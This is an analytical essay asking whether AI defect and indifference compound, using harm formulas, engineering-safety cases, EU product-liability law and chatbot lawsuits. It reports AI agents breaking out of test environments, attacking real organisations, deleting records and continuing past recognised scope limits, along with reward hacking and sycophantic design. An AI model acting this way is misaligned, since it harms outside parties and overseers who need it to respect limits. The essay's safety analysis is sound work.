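Investors have spent billions on the promise of superhuman AI, but progress is slow outside fields with plenty of good data. To keep the money coming, AI companies need their products to take over jobs, so they sell these products as replacements for experts before they are ready. For example, an architecture firm fires 99% of its architects. Customers describe their building to a friendly chatbot, which fills in specifications for an ordinary design program, and poorly paid workers secretly step in when a customer gets frustrated.

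One developer uses the service to design an apartment block. The building has no boiler room, its walls grow black mould, and wheelchair users can't get up the steps. He still makes more money than he would have with human architects, because investors are subsidising the price of the service. The tenants suffer from the mistakes, and a housing shortage leaves them nowhere better to go.

Other professions follow. When experts object, the companies dismiss them as people protecting their jobs, and use their control of the media to drown out criticism. The public gets out of the habit of thinking for itself. A shrinking group of real experts tries to patch the errors in air traffic control, electricity and supply chains. Finally, an official who believes in the technology connects an AI warning system to nuclear weapons. The system has passed its benchmarks, and an AI code checker has found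 no errors in it, but the system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

The writer considers this outcome very unlikely and expects a public backlash to prevent it. But it could happen with much less capable AI than most disaster scenarios require, because the AI only has to be good enough to fool people. A perfectly kind system could start the same war, and its kindness might make people trust it more. Better technology wouldn't necessarily help, because the danger remains as long as people's confidence in it grows faster than it improves.

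Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology gives some reason to doubt that professionals would be so careless. It discusses a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI, much of it for mundane jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Even an unreliable system can help catch errors when used this way. Malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from handing over their decisions. In the story, the government has waived nearly all building rules and liability, so the developer has no such reason to be careful.

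### Why anyone relies on a system that fails

People normally stop using a tool that doesn't work. If broken AI does most of the harm, something must keep it in use.

Deception is part of the answer, since a buyer may believe the seller's claims. But buyers tend to stop believing them when the errors hurt them. Some of ScaleFactor's customers received accounts full of mistakes and went back to hiring accountants. The tenants in the story can't replace the chatbot, because the person who chose it doesn't live in the building. A person wrongly denied benefits by a government program can't switch programs either.

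Deception also cannot explain why an organisation keeps using a system after it knows about the errors. According to Raji and colleagues, New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%. The most natural explanation for such cases is that the deployer is indifferent. It may instead be incompetent and not understand its own results. But if it doesn't try to understand them when people's homes or visas are at stake, that is also a sign of how little weight it gives those people.

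Some defects occur even when an organisation cares about safety. In 2014, Nest Labs had a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could silence by waving at it. The company discovered in testing that someone might do this by accident, and a recall followed. The flaw could have killed people, but Nest was able to find it and act on it because it was looking for such problems. A company that cared less might have left the alarms in use.

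People can also come to rely on a defective system because it usually works. If a system is right 95% of the time and sounds just as confident when it is wrong, its users may stop checking it. No one has to act in bad faith for this to happen. But such a system is a poor example of one that doesn't work, because part of the danger is that it works well enough for people to trust it.

The view therefore gives a good reason to pay less attention to the AI system's values, but not to the values of the people who deploy it. The tenants in the story would still have mould however kind the chatbot was.

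### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A September essay in Savage Minds treats this as proof that AI systems are unintelligent and "unable to follow basic instructions". It concludes that the danger is that people give important decisions to stupid machines.

Others blame ordinary security failures. According to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, OpenAI had told the model to pursue advanced attack methods, and a vulnerability in the test environment gave it internet access. Security experts said it might not have been able to "go rogue" otherwise.

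Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answers three ways of dismissing the attack. Some people called it a marketing stunt. The columnist replies that this makes little sense, because OpenAI lost control of its models for days without noticing and law enforcement got involved. Others said that a statistical system has no intentions, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. He replies that models trained to achieve objectives are going to ever greater lengths to achieve them, and that a company under attack has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient or where it got the idea.

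His reply is convincing on the main point. OpenAI said that its models had found and exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about, which takes considerable skill. The agents did not stay inside the test, but they may have been able to, since a competent agent that gave no weight to the limits, or to the people outside them, would have behaved in the same way. Raji and colleagues were right that AI has to work before it can work too well, but it now works at hacking.

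The attack also challenges the claim that risks arise at deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and Hugging Face had not chosen to rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded a related point in May, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that businesses may take decades to reorganise around AI, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. They recommend strengthening society's defences, with rewards for people who report security flaws and more help for schools, hospitals and power grids. Automated tools have long been better than unaided humans at finding vulnerabilities, and defenders have used them too. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same defences would help against an agent that attacks without being asked.

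Skill at hacking doesn't make agents competent at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay that argues from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The faults in OpenAI's test environment also still matter, however skilled the agents were at hacking. The agents might never have found a way out if they had been less capable or if the security had been better.

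## The view that the two failures compound

People who believe that defect and indifference compound in AI systems usually have something like the following example in mind. A nurse who often misreads prescriptions can still avoid most of the harm by double-checking them, asking a colleague, and stopping when a dose looks odd. A careless nurse who reads prescriptions well has few errors to catch. A nurse with both faults makes many errors and catches few of them.

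The two failures could compound in three ways. Indifference could remove the habits that catch errors. Errors could keep a caring system from seeing the facts it needs to avoid harm. Or a single cause could produce both failures in the same system. All three are plausible, but only the first would by itself make the combined effect worse than the sum of the separate effects.

### Indifference removes the habits that catch errors

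Suppose the software that schedules home visits to elderly clients misreads an address, and a carer goes to the wrong house. A caring system would check whether the visit took place, ask someone for the right address, and stop sending staff to the wrong one. Each step takes time, which slightly lowers G in the formula G − w × H, and the benefit is almost entirely a lower H. If w is zero, the system has a reason to skip these steps.

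Indifference removes only the checks that protect other people, so an indifferent system may still look for errors that would hurt its own goal. A trading agent, for example, may confirm a price before it buys.

A recent case fits this pattern. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company and found a real one with a similar name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned that assumption. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

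The mistaken assumption would have done little harm if the model had asked before attacking, and a lack of caution would have done little harm without the mistake, because the intended target did not exist. The incident is therefore a plausible example of compounding. However, Opus 4.7 was not completely indifferent, since it went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

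### Errors hide what a caring system needs to know

A caring system can't act to prevent harm it fails to predict. If scheduling software wrongly records that a carer has visited a client, for example, nothing will prompt it to raise an alarm.

In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet, and it broke into outsiders' accounts. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but this may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns. Anthropic also thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing, so the mistake may not have been independent of its goal.

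Errors like these are a good reason to worry about caring systems, but they count against the view that the two failures compound. An error that hides a harm makes a caring system behave like an indifferent one. The same error does no additional harm in an indifferent system, which would have ignored the harm anyway.

Suppose the hidden harm is 10 units. A competent, caring system avoids it, and each of the other three kinds of system causes it. The additive contrast is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10. The two failures overlap completely because either one causes the full harm and having both adds nothing.

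### One cause can produce both failures

In an October 2026 essay in Social Europe, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, argues that the way AI companies train their models may be causing both failures. Companies use reinforcement learning to raise scores such as user approval or the share of simple tasks completed. Acemoglu thinks these scores are poor measures of what people want, and that training on them leads to flattery, cheating and overconfidence in wrong answers. Overconfidence is a defect, while cheating suggests that a model gives little weight to the people who rely on its work.

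He suspects that the damage spreads because companies keep adjusting the same model for coding, legal work and advanced mathematics, instead of using a separate application for each. An adjustment that raises the model's score in one area might distort its behaviour in others. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work.

Acemoglu says that nobody can be sure whether this is happening, because the models are complex and opaque. His main example also supports only half of the argument. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent noted in its log that the planned exploit was outside the intended scope. It favoured continuing anyway, because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same. This suggests that the agent was indifferent to a limit it had recognised, but gives no evidence that it misjudged where the limit was.

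Flawed training is at least common enough to be a plausible cause. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using. These included broken tasks, misconfigurations and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Only training experiments can show whether such flaws make a model both defective and amoral.

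The economist Joshua Gans disputes the choice Acemoglu offers between superintelligence and distorted intelligence. He replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) that the recent incidents involve both at once, which is what AI safety researchers have traditionally feared. If he is right, bad training might produce a competent, indifferent system rather than one with both failures.

#### Common-cause failure

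Nuclear engineers have studied failures with a shared cause for decades. A plant may have two valves so that one can work if the other fails, but the spare gives little protection if the same mistake can disable both. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines a common-cause failure as one in which several redundant components fail from a shared cause during the period when the plant needs them. The report calls the link between the components a "coupling factor". Two valves might share a design, for example, or a maintenance staff.

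A common cause can make components fail in different ways. In the report's example, poor control of procedures leads to a wrongly set switch on one valve, and it could also lead someone to install the packing wrongly on the other. An inspector who found the second valve's switch correctly set would still not have ruled out a common-cause failure. Similarly, bad training could make a model overconfident at one task and prone to cheating at another, even though these look like unrelated faults.

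The NRC also wants operators to correct both the faulty part and the cause of the fault. If a page is missing from an emergency manual, the operator may need to review how it controls all its procedures. Acemoglu applies similar reasoning to AI, recommending simpler scores that are harder to game and applications that each stick to a narrow field. Gans objects that such restrictions would have ruled out the ways people use AI today, and he is optimistic that society can deal with the risks as they appear.

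A shared cause makes the two failures occur together more often, but it doesn't increase the harm done by a system that has both. Suppose that, of 100 AI systems, 10 have a defect and 10 are indifferent. As in the earlier example, a system does 1 unit of harm with neither failure, 4 with a defect, 24 with indifference and 36 with both. If the failures are unrelated, about one system has both, and the total harm is 369 units. If a shared cause puts both failures into the same 10 systems, the total is 450.

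The extra 81 units come from nine more systems with both failures, each of which adds 9 units through compounding. If the failures did not compound, concentrating them in the same systems would leave the total unchanged. The nuclear case is so serious because the failures compound strongly there. Losing one of two valves may do no harm, but losing both may cause a disaster.

### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

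People who want safer AI often ask for more reliable AI. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that engineers commonly confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which she defines as events involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant that always meets its production targets while leaking toxins is reliable but unsafe.

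A system can also be unreliable but safe. A machine that shuts down whenever a part fails may not finish its work, but it may not hurt anyone either. Human operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that turns out to be dangerous. By the usual definition they are unreliable, because they didn't follow their instructions. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators contributed to the accident by doing what they had been trained to do.

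Leveson distinguishes a system's requirements, which come from its mission, from the constraints on how it may meet them. The plant's mission is to produce chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison the neighbours. In the formula, G measures success at the mission and w × H serves as a constraint. An indifferent system has a mission without the constraint, so making it more reliable improves its performance at the mission but does not protect the neighbours.

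Leveson also shows how two things can together cause a loss that neither would cause alone. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its landing legs during its descent in 1999, the legs produced spurious signals, as expected. But the software treated the signals as a sign that the spacecraft had landed and shut down the engines too early, causing it to crash. The legs and the software had each worked as specified, so testing either for faults would not have revealed the danger.

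The crash clearly resulted from an interaction between two components. It shows why testing an AI system's accuracy and its concern for people separately might miss harm that depends on how the two combine. But neither component had failed, so the crash isn't evidence that defect and indifference compound.

### When the combination is worst, and when it compounds

An indifferent system can hurt people through its mistakes, and also by succeeding at a goal that conflicts with their welfare. Whether a defect makes such a system more dangerous depends on which does more harm. The following model is an invented illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. It gives the average harm per task as

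harm = (1 − c)(1 − sw)A + c(1 − w)gP

where

- **c** is competence, the share of tasks that the system carries out correctly
- **w** is the weight on people's welfare, which is either 0 or 1 here
- **s** is the share of errors that a caring system catches before they do harm
- **A** is the loss from each uncaught error
- **g** is the share of tasks in which the system's goal conflicts with people's welfare
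- **P** is the loss when the system competently pursues such a goal

The first half of the formula is harm from errors, and the second half is harm from success. A caring system has a w of 1, so it catches some of its errors and never pursues a goal at people's expense. An indifferent system catches none of its errors and pursues its goal even at people's expense.

Suppose a competent system gets 95% of tasks right and a defective one gets 80% right. Care leads a system to catch 80% of its errors, and each uncaught error causes 100 units of harm. The system's goal conflicts with people's welfare in 5% of tasks, and each time it succeeds at one of these, it causes 400 units of harm.

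| System | Harm from errors | Harm from success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, caring | 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defective, caring | 0.20 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Competent, indifferent | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.95 × 0.05 × 400 = 19 | 24 |
| Defective, indifferent | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.80 × 0.05 × 400 = 16 | 36 |

These totals are the four harms from the earlier example, so the failures compound by 9 units. The defect reduces the harm the indifferent system causes when it succeeds from 19 units to 16, but the additional errors add much more than 3 units of harm.

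The result changes if success is more damaging. With P at 4,000 instead of 400, the competent, indifferent system does 195 units of harm and the defective, indifferent one does 180. The system with both failures is no longer the worst of the four, because its mistakes often stop it from doing something more harmful.

Looking at a single task shows where the change happens. Suppose that a defect makes a system fail at a task that it would otherwise have done correctly. In an indifferent system, success would have cost people gP on average, and the error costs them A. The defect therefore makes the indifferent system more harmful only if

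A > gP

The system with both failures always does more harm than the defective but caring one, which catches some errors and pursues no harmful goals. So this condition is enough to make the system with both failures the worst of the four.

For the failures to compound, the defect must also add more harm to the indifferent system than it adds to the caring one. In a caring system, success would have cost people nothing, and an error costs them (1 − s)A on average because care catches the rest. The failures therefore compound only if

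A − gP > (1 − s)A

which simplifies to

sA > gP

Since care doesn't catch every error, s is below 1 and this second condition is harder to meet. With the numbers above, the system with both failures is the worst when gP is below 100, but the failures compound only when gP is below 80. The contrast is (sA − gP) multiplied by the loss of competence, which is 0.15 here.

| P | gP | Competent, indifferent | Defective, indifferent | Contrast | Worst system |
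|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 24 | 36 | +9 | Both failures |
| 1,800 | 90 | 90.5 | 92 | −1.5 | Both failures |
| 4,000 | 200 | 195 | 180 | −18 | Competent, indifferent |

In the middle row, the system with both failures does the most harm, but the failures don't compound. The defect adds 1.5 units of harm to the indifferent system, less than the 3 units it adds to the caring system.

The two failures are most likely to compound when the system's goal is harmless and its mistakes are serious but easy to catch. Opus 4.7's exercise fits this description, because an attack on a fictional company would have hurt nobody and a single question could have prevented the attack on a real one. A recommender that feeds addiction is nearly the opposite, because its mistakes usually do little harm, but a well-chosen recommendation may keep someone watching for another hour.

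The more errors a caring system can't detect, the lower s is. If care catches no errors, sA is zero and the failures cannot compound, whatever the other numbers are.

### What the model leaves out

The model measures harm per task, and its most important omission is exposure, since people will usually give more authority and more tasks to a system that works better. With P at 400, the system with both failures does 36 units of harm per task and the competent, indifferent one does 24. If competent systems get twice as many tasks, the competent, indifferent system does 48 units for every 36 done by the system with both failures. The failures stop compounding once competent systems get about 1.4 times as many tasks as defective ones.

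Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests this matters in practice. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the company's documentation, describes the model as the best-aligned Anthropic had released, but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly. People also find its methods harder to follow and have an incentive to supervise it less. Anthropic said in its risk report that it used the model heavily for coding and generating data. The company had also seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

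A system's exposure doesn't always match its competence. People may overestimate the system, as they did the architects' chatbot, or a careless company may give it too much authority. In either case, a system with both failures would do more harm than the model predicts.

The model also assumes that an error does the same harm however competent the system is. Leveson gives an engineering counterexample. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does because the pressure inside is higher. If a competent AI system makes rarer but more harmful mistakes, a defect adds less harm than the model implies.

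In the model, care also has no downside. In reality, a scheduling system that stopped at every doubt might leave clients without visits. Leveson notes that engineers sometimes have to choose between retreating to a safe state and continuing with the task at greater risk. When stopping is dangerous, a caring system needs the competence to judge whether stopping or continuing is worse.

People can also change A and P, which the model treats as fixed. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 paper on system safety, says the most effective approaches eliminate hazards or make them much less likely without relying on redundancy. For instance, engineers can replace a dangerous material with a safe one or fit an interlock, a device that blocks an unsafe action. Similarly, an AI agent without permission to delete a company's records can't delete them, either by mistake or in pursuit of its goal. Such limits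 protect people whether or not the two failures compound.

A formula with so few terms can also hide differences between the ways AI causes harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal equation. They point out that people can misuse a system with little autonomy to cause severe harm, while other disasters may depend more on how companies deploy AI. The model here works better for comparing versions of one product than for ranking very different systems.

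Finally, the model treats c and w as separate quantities, so engineers could improve one without changing the other. This assumption is wrong if giving no weight to people is itself a form of incompetence.

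## The view that defect and indifference are one failure

A care agency that asks scheduling software for cheap routes presumably doesn't want its clients to die. If the software drops the frailest clients to save money, many people would say that it isn't doing what the agency meant it to do, and on this view its indifference to those clients is another defect.

Some philosophers argue that a machine that cares about nothing cannot have good judgment, so indifference leads to incompetence. Product-liability law instead treats disregard for people's safety as a defect in itself, however well the product does its job.

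If either argument shows that the two failures are identical, it makes no sense to ask whether they compound. The additive contrast compares four kinds of system, including one that is competent and indifferent. If indifference is a defect, no such system exists, so the contrast cannot show how much harm indifference does alone.

### From indifference to defect

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland tried to explain why computers handle ordinary language so poorly. He wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". One of his examples is a sentence about someone who left a raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet. Readers know that "it" means the raincoat because they know why people put wet things in bathtubs. But to get the point of a fable about a father who has lost his son, Haugeland thought, a reader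 also needs some sense of what it is to have a life in which things matter.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed the idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", and accepts that it can be extremely powerful. He contrasts it with "judgment", which requires a commitment to the world and not only to one's description of it. His argument runs roughly as follows, with a map added here as an illustration:

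1. A description of the world is different from the world. A map may show a bridge that has collapsed.
2. Someone with judgment gives up the description when it conflicts with the world. A driver who sees that the bridge is gone stops, whatever the map shows.
3. Doing this in situations that nobody planned for requires caring whether the description is true.
4. Today's computers don't care whether their descriptions are true.
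5. Today's computers therefore lack judgment, however well they reckon.

Judgment is a competence, so a system without it is defective at any task that needs it. Smith worries that people will rely on reckoning where they need judgment, and that they will be so impressed by reckoning that they start to expect less of human thought. He doesn't conclude that AI is useless.

### Systems that do well without caring

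Language models now routinely interpret sentences like Haugeland's raincoat example correctly, without any sign of caring about what the sentences describe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also needed an accurate picture of the software they exploited, so something kept that picture accurate enough without any evident concern for truth.

Smith could reply that the models' judgment comes from the people who wrote the training text, and that those people did care about what they were describing. He could also predict that the models will fail in situations unlike anything in that text. Anthropic's security incidents give this reply some support, because two of its models kept to a mistaken description of their surroundings despite evidence against it.

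But people who care a great deal also cling to mistaken beliefs, as when a devoted doctor sticks to a first diagnosis for too long. And engineers can build a machine that checks its description against the world. For example, a flight computer may compare several sensors and ignore one that disagrees with the rest. Smith could say the engineers did the caring for the computer. That seems right, but it means a machine can perform well without caring about anything itself. The third step of the argument is therefore doubtful as a claim about performance. If Smith means only that we shouldn't call such performance "judgment", he may be right, but then his argument doesn't predict that an indifferent machine will make more mistakes.

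An even bigger problem is that caring about truth is different from caring about people. A poisoner, for example, needs to get the dose right. In the formula G − w × H, Smith's argument is about whether a system takes the trouble to estimate G and H correctly, while indifference is about the weight w. Smith includes ethical commitment in his account of judgment, so he could deny that the poisoner has judgment, but the poisoner could still get the dose right and kill someone.

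A weaker version of the argument still holds. If w is zero, the estimate of H never affects what the system does, so the system has no incentive to make it accurate. A recommender rewarded for clicks may never learn to tell which viewers are becoming addicted. This ignorance adds no harm while the recommender stays indifferent. But if an engineer tries to repair the recommender by raising w, it might give weight to addiction without being able to recognise it.

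### A product can work and still be defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs when manufacturers must compensate people injured by defective products. It covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. According to a European Parliament summary, it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

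Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Fitness for use is not the test. A court has to consider what the public at large can expect, given the product's purpose, presentation, intended users and foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a child's. A manufacturer can't avoid liability just by listing every possible side effect. It also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour hurts someone.

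Suppose a frail client falls and lies on the floor for two days because competent but indifferent scheduling software dropped her visits. A court could find the software defective even if an engineer found that it met its specification. The court could reach the same conclusion if the software had tried to send a carer but misread the address. The client would have to show that the product was unsafe and injured her, but not whether indifference or error was responsible.

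The legal category also leaves out many systems that are defective in the ordinary sense. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable under the directive. Software that falsely accused people of benefit fraud, as Michigan's MIDAS did, could cost them a lot of money without giving them a claim, though they might have one if the accusation also caused a medically recognised psychological illness.

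### Where fault still matters

The directive imposes liability without fault, so a manufacturer can owe compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution. Fault-based liability depends on what the manufacturer did. Broadly, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a risk it should have foreseen, and reckless if it knowingly takes a serious risk without a good reason. The directive leaves national laws on fault in place. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it on 11 February 2025, Lexis+ reports.

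Recklessness is close to deployer indifference, because a reckless company foresees the harm and gives it too little weight. Negligence may come from indifference or from honest incompetence. Fault-based law therefore keeps part of the distinction between defect and indifference, which product liability ignores, but applies it to people and companies, not to machines.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a gap in criminal law. An AI agent can't have criminal intent, because the law treats it as software or property. If it commits a crime that neither its user nor its developer could foresee, there may be nobody to hold responsible. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it called this "very wise". He later entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook thinks a person who encouraged him like this would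 probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement contributed to the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

Krook proposes strict liability for users who take commonly known risks with agents, and strict-liability offences for developers whose systems harm the public. Prosecutors could then hold someone responsible without showing that anyone had a guilty mind.

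### Two lawsuits over chatbots

American courts have begun to consider whether a chatbot's design can be defective. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she alleged a Character.AI chatbot encouraged him to take his own life. She argued that the companies should be strictly liable for failing to protect minors who used the product in foreseeable ways. According to Futurism, she and her lawyers also accused the company of fault, arguing that it had released the product recklessly.

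The companies replied that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that the US Constitution protects its messages as speech. On 21 May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. According to Moody's, in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge saw the claims as concerning design features, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The EU directive makes a similar distinction, covering software but not information such as the contents of an e-book.

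Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court determined that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of these claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes defendants' perspective, describes that question as still open. The case resolved neither that question nor whether the chatbot was defective. In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle this and similar lawsuits, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

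*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a 16-year-old who also died by suicide. His family sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve and said a top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse".

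If the family's allegation is true, the failure was largely the deployer's indifference, because the company had a way to intervene and didn't use it. Plaintiffs in the wider group of ChatGPT cases also allege a "sycophantic design", meaning that OpenAI built a system that pleases users even when this endangers them. In that case, the indifference would be in the system's objective. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI tested the system too little, which could have left defects undiscovered. A single product-liability claim can include all three allegations.

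These allegations are unproven. In early 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine*. Coordination puts the cases under one court's management but doesn't decide who is right. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If a court accepts that description, it might reject the product-liability claims without considering whether the design was safe.

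Eight state attorneys general separately filed more lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes. The states allege that the company made unfounded safety claims and failed to deal with dangers it should have known about. They also accuse it of falsely describing its product as "trustworthy and reliable", so their complaints cover both unsafe behaviour and unreliability.

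### One label, two repairs

There are good reasons for the law to use one label for both failures. Injured people can rarely find out what went wrong inside a complex product, and the EU revised its rules partly because claimants struggled to gather evidence. A manufacturer that has to pay either way also has an incentive to fix the problem, though it still has to work out which of the two failures caused it.

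Suppose a chatbot is talking to a user in distress and can either continue the conversation or refer the user to a helpline. Continuing earns 5 points toward the chatbot's goal but does 10 points of harm. A referral earns 2 points and does no harm. The defective versions estimate the harm of continuing at 1 point, and the indifferent versions have a w of 0.

| System | Estimated harm of continuing | w | Score for continuing | Score for referring | Choice |
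|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, caring | 10 | 1 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 2 | Refers |
| Defective, caring | 1 | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2 | Continues |
| Competent, indifferent | 10 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 | Continues |
| Defective, indifferent | 1 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 | Continues |

Three of the four chatbots do exactly the same thing to the user, and a court might call all three defective, but they need different repairs. Better training in recognising distress would fix the defective, caring chatbot. It would not help the competent, indifferent one, which has already recognised the distress and needs a different objective.

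Raising w could also fix the defective, caring chatbot, but only if w went above 3. The chatbot might then start referring people to a helpline over worries it had correctly estimated to be trivial.

The chatbot with both failures will continue the conversation as before if engineers correct only its estimate or only its objective. They might then conclude that the repair was useless and undo it, even though the chatbot needs both repairs. People who treat defect and indifference as one failure are especially likely to make this mistake, because they have no reason to look for a second cause after fixing the first.

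### Why harm alone proves neither failure

A simpler argument for the one-failure view is that any system that seriously hurts people has obviously failed. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, criticises similar reasoning about misalignment. A harmful outcome doesn't by itself show that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident or because of something outside the model. A misaligned system may also happen to harm nobody.

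Großmann mainly worries that people can reconstruct an intention after the fact. They can call almost any harm "unintended" once it has happened, so misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure and no evidence could count against it. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have considered the system aligned. If transformers later contributed to a disaster, judging the system by its consequences would imply that it had been misaligned all along.

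He recommends fixing the standard in advance, as negligence law does when it judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Product-liability law doesn't treat every injury as proof of a defect. The EU directive, for example, mentions national schemes to compensate people for medicines that "cause harm without being defective".

The same reasoning applies to defect and indifference. Großmann cites research on software that tells police where to patrol. More patrols in a district lead police to observe more crime there, and the software then sends still more patrols. This can happen even if the police accurately observe the crime rate wherever they go, so a city's policing could become badly skewed without any false records. The outcome alone wouldn't show whether the designers had overlooked the feedback or had known about it and not cared.

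The care agency's managers face a similar question about what they intended. After a client dies, they will say they never wanted cheap routes if a client would die as a result. The software failed at its task if they had told it beforehand to protect frail clients. But if they had asked only for cheap routes, it did what they asked, and the indifference was in the objective they gave it.

Setting the standard in advance is harder for an AI system with many uses. Großmann argues that human values conflict and change, and that AI may help change them. But a standard can be useful without capturing all human values. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond the intended scope of their task, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the attack a "misalignment incident". That description would fit even if the attack had failed and Hugging Face had lost nothing.

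## Whether an incident can be traced to error or to indifference

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The company blamed the set-up of the tests more than the models, which had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic instead attributed the attacks to recklessness and to reasoning biased in favour of carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

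In effect, the company moved from blaming a defect towards blaming indifference, mainly because its researchers had experimented on the models, not because they had found worse damage.

### Four tests

A harmful act alone rarely shows which failure caused it. In the earlier example of a chatbot talking to a user in distress, three of the four versions did the same thing. To tell them apart, an investigator can give the system the fact it seems to have missed, repeat the run, change what the system is rewarded for, or read its records for signs of what it had already worked out.

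In that example, a referral to a helpline earned 2 points, and continuing the conversation did 10 points of harm. If R is the reward for continuing and H is the harm that the chatbot expects, it continues when

R − w × H > 2

The chatbot continues once R rises above 2 + w × H. An investigator can find this switching point by varying the reward, then tell the chatbot the true harm and look for it again.

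| System | Switching point at first | Switching point once it knows the true harm |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, caring | 12 | 12 |
| Defective, caring | 3 | 12 |
| Competent, indifferent | 2 | 2 |
| Defective, indifferent | 2 | 2 |

The actual reward was 5, so only the competent, caring chatbot made the referral. Varying the reward shows that the defective, caring chatbot and the indifferent ones switch their choice at rewards just 1 point apart, but the gap grows to 10 once the chatbot knows the true harm. Neither test separates the two indifferent chatbots, because their estimates of harm don't affect what they do. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find those estimates in their records. Real models don't make the same choice every time, so an investigator would also have to repeat each test to locate the reward at which they switch.

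### What happened in Anthropic's tests

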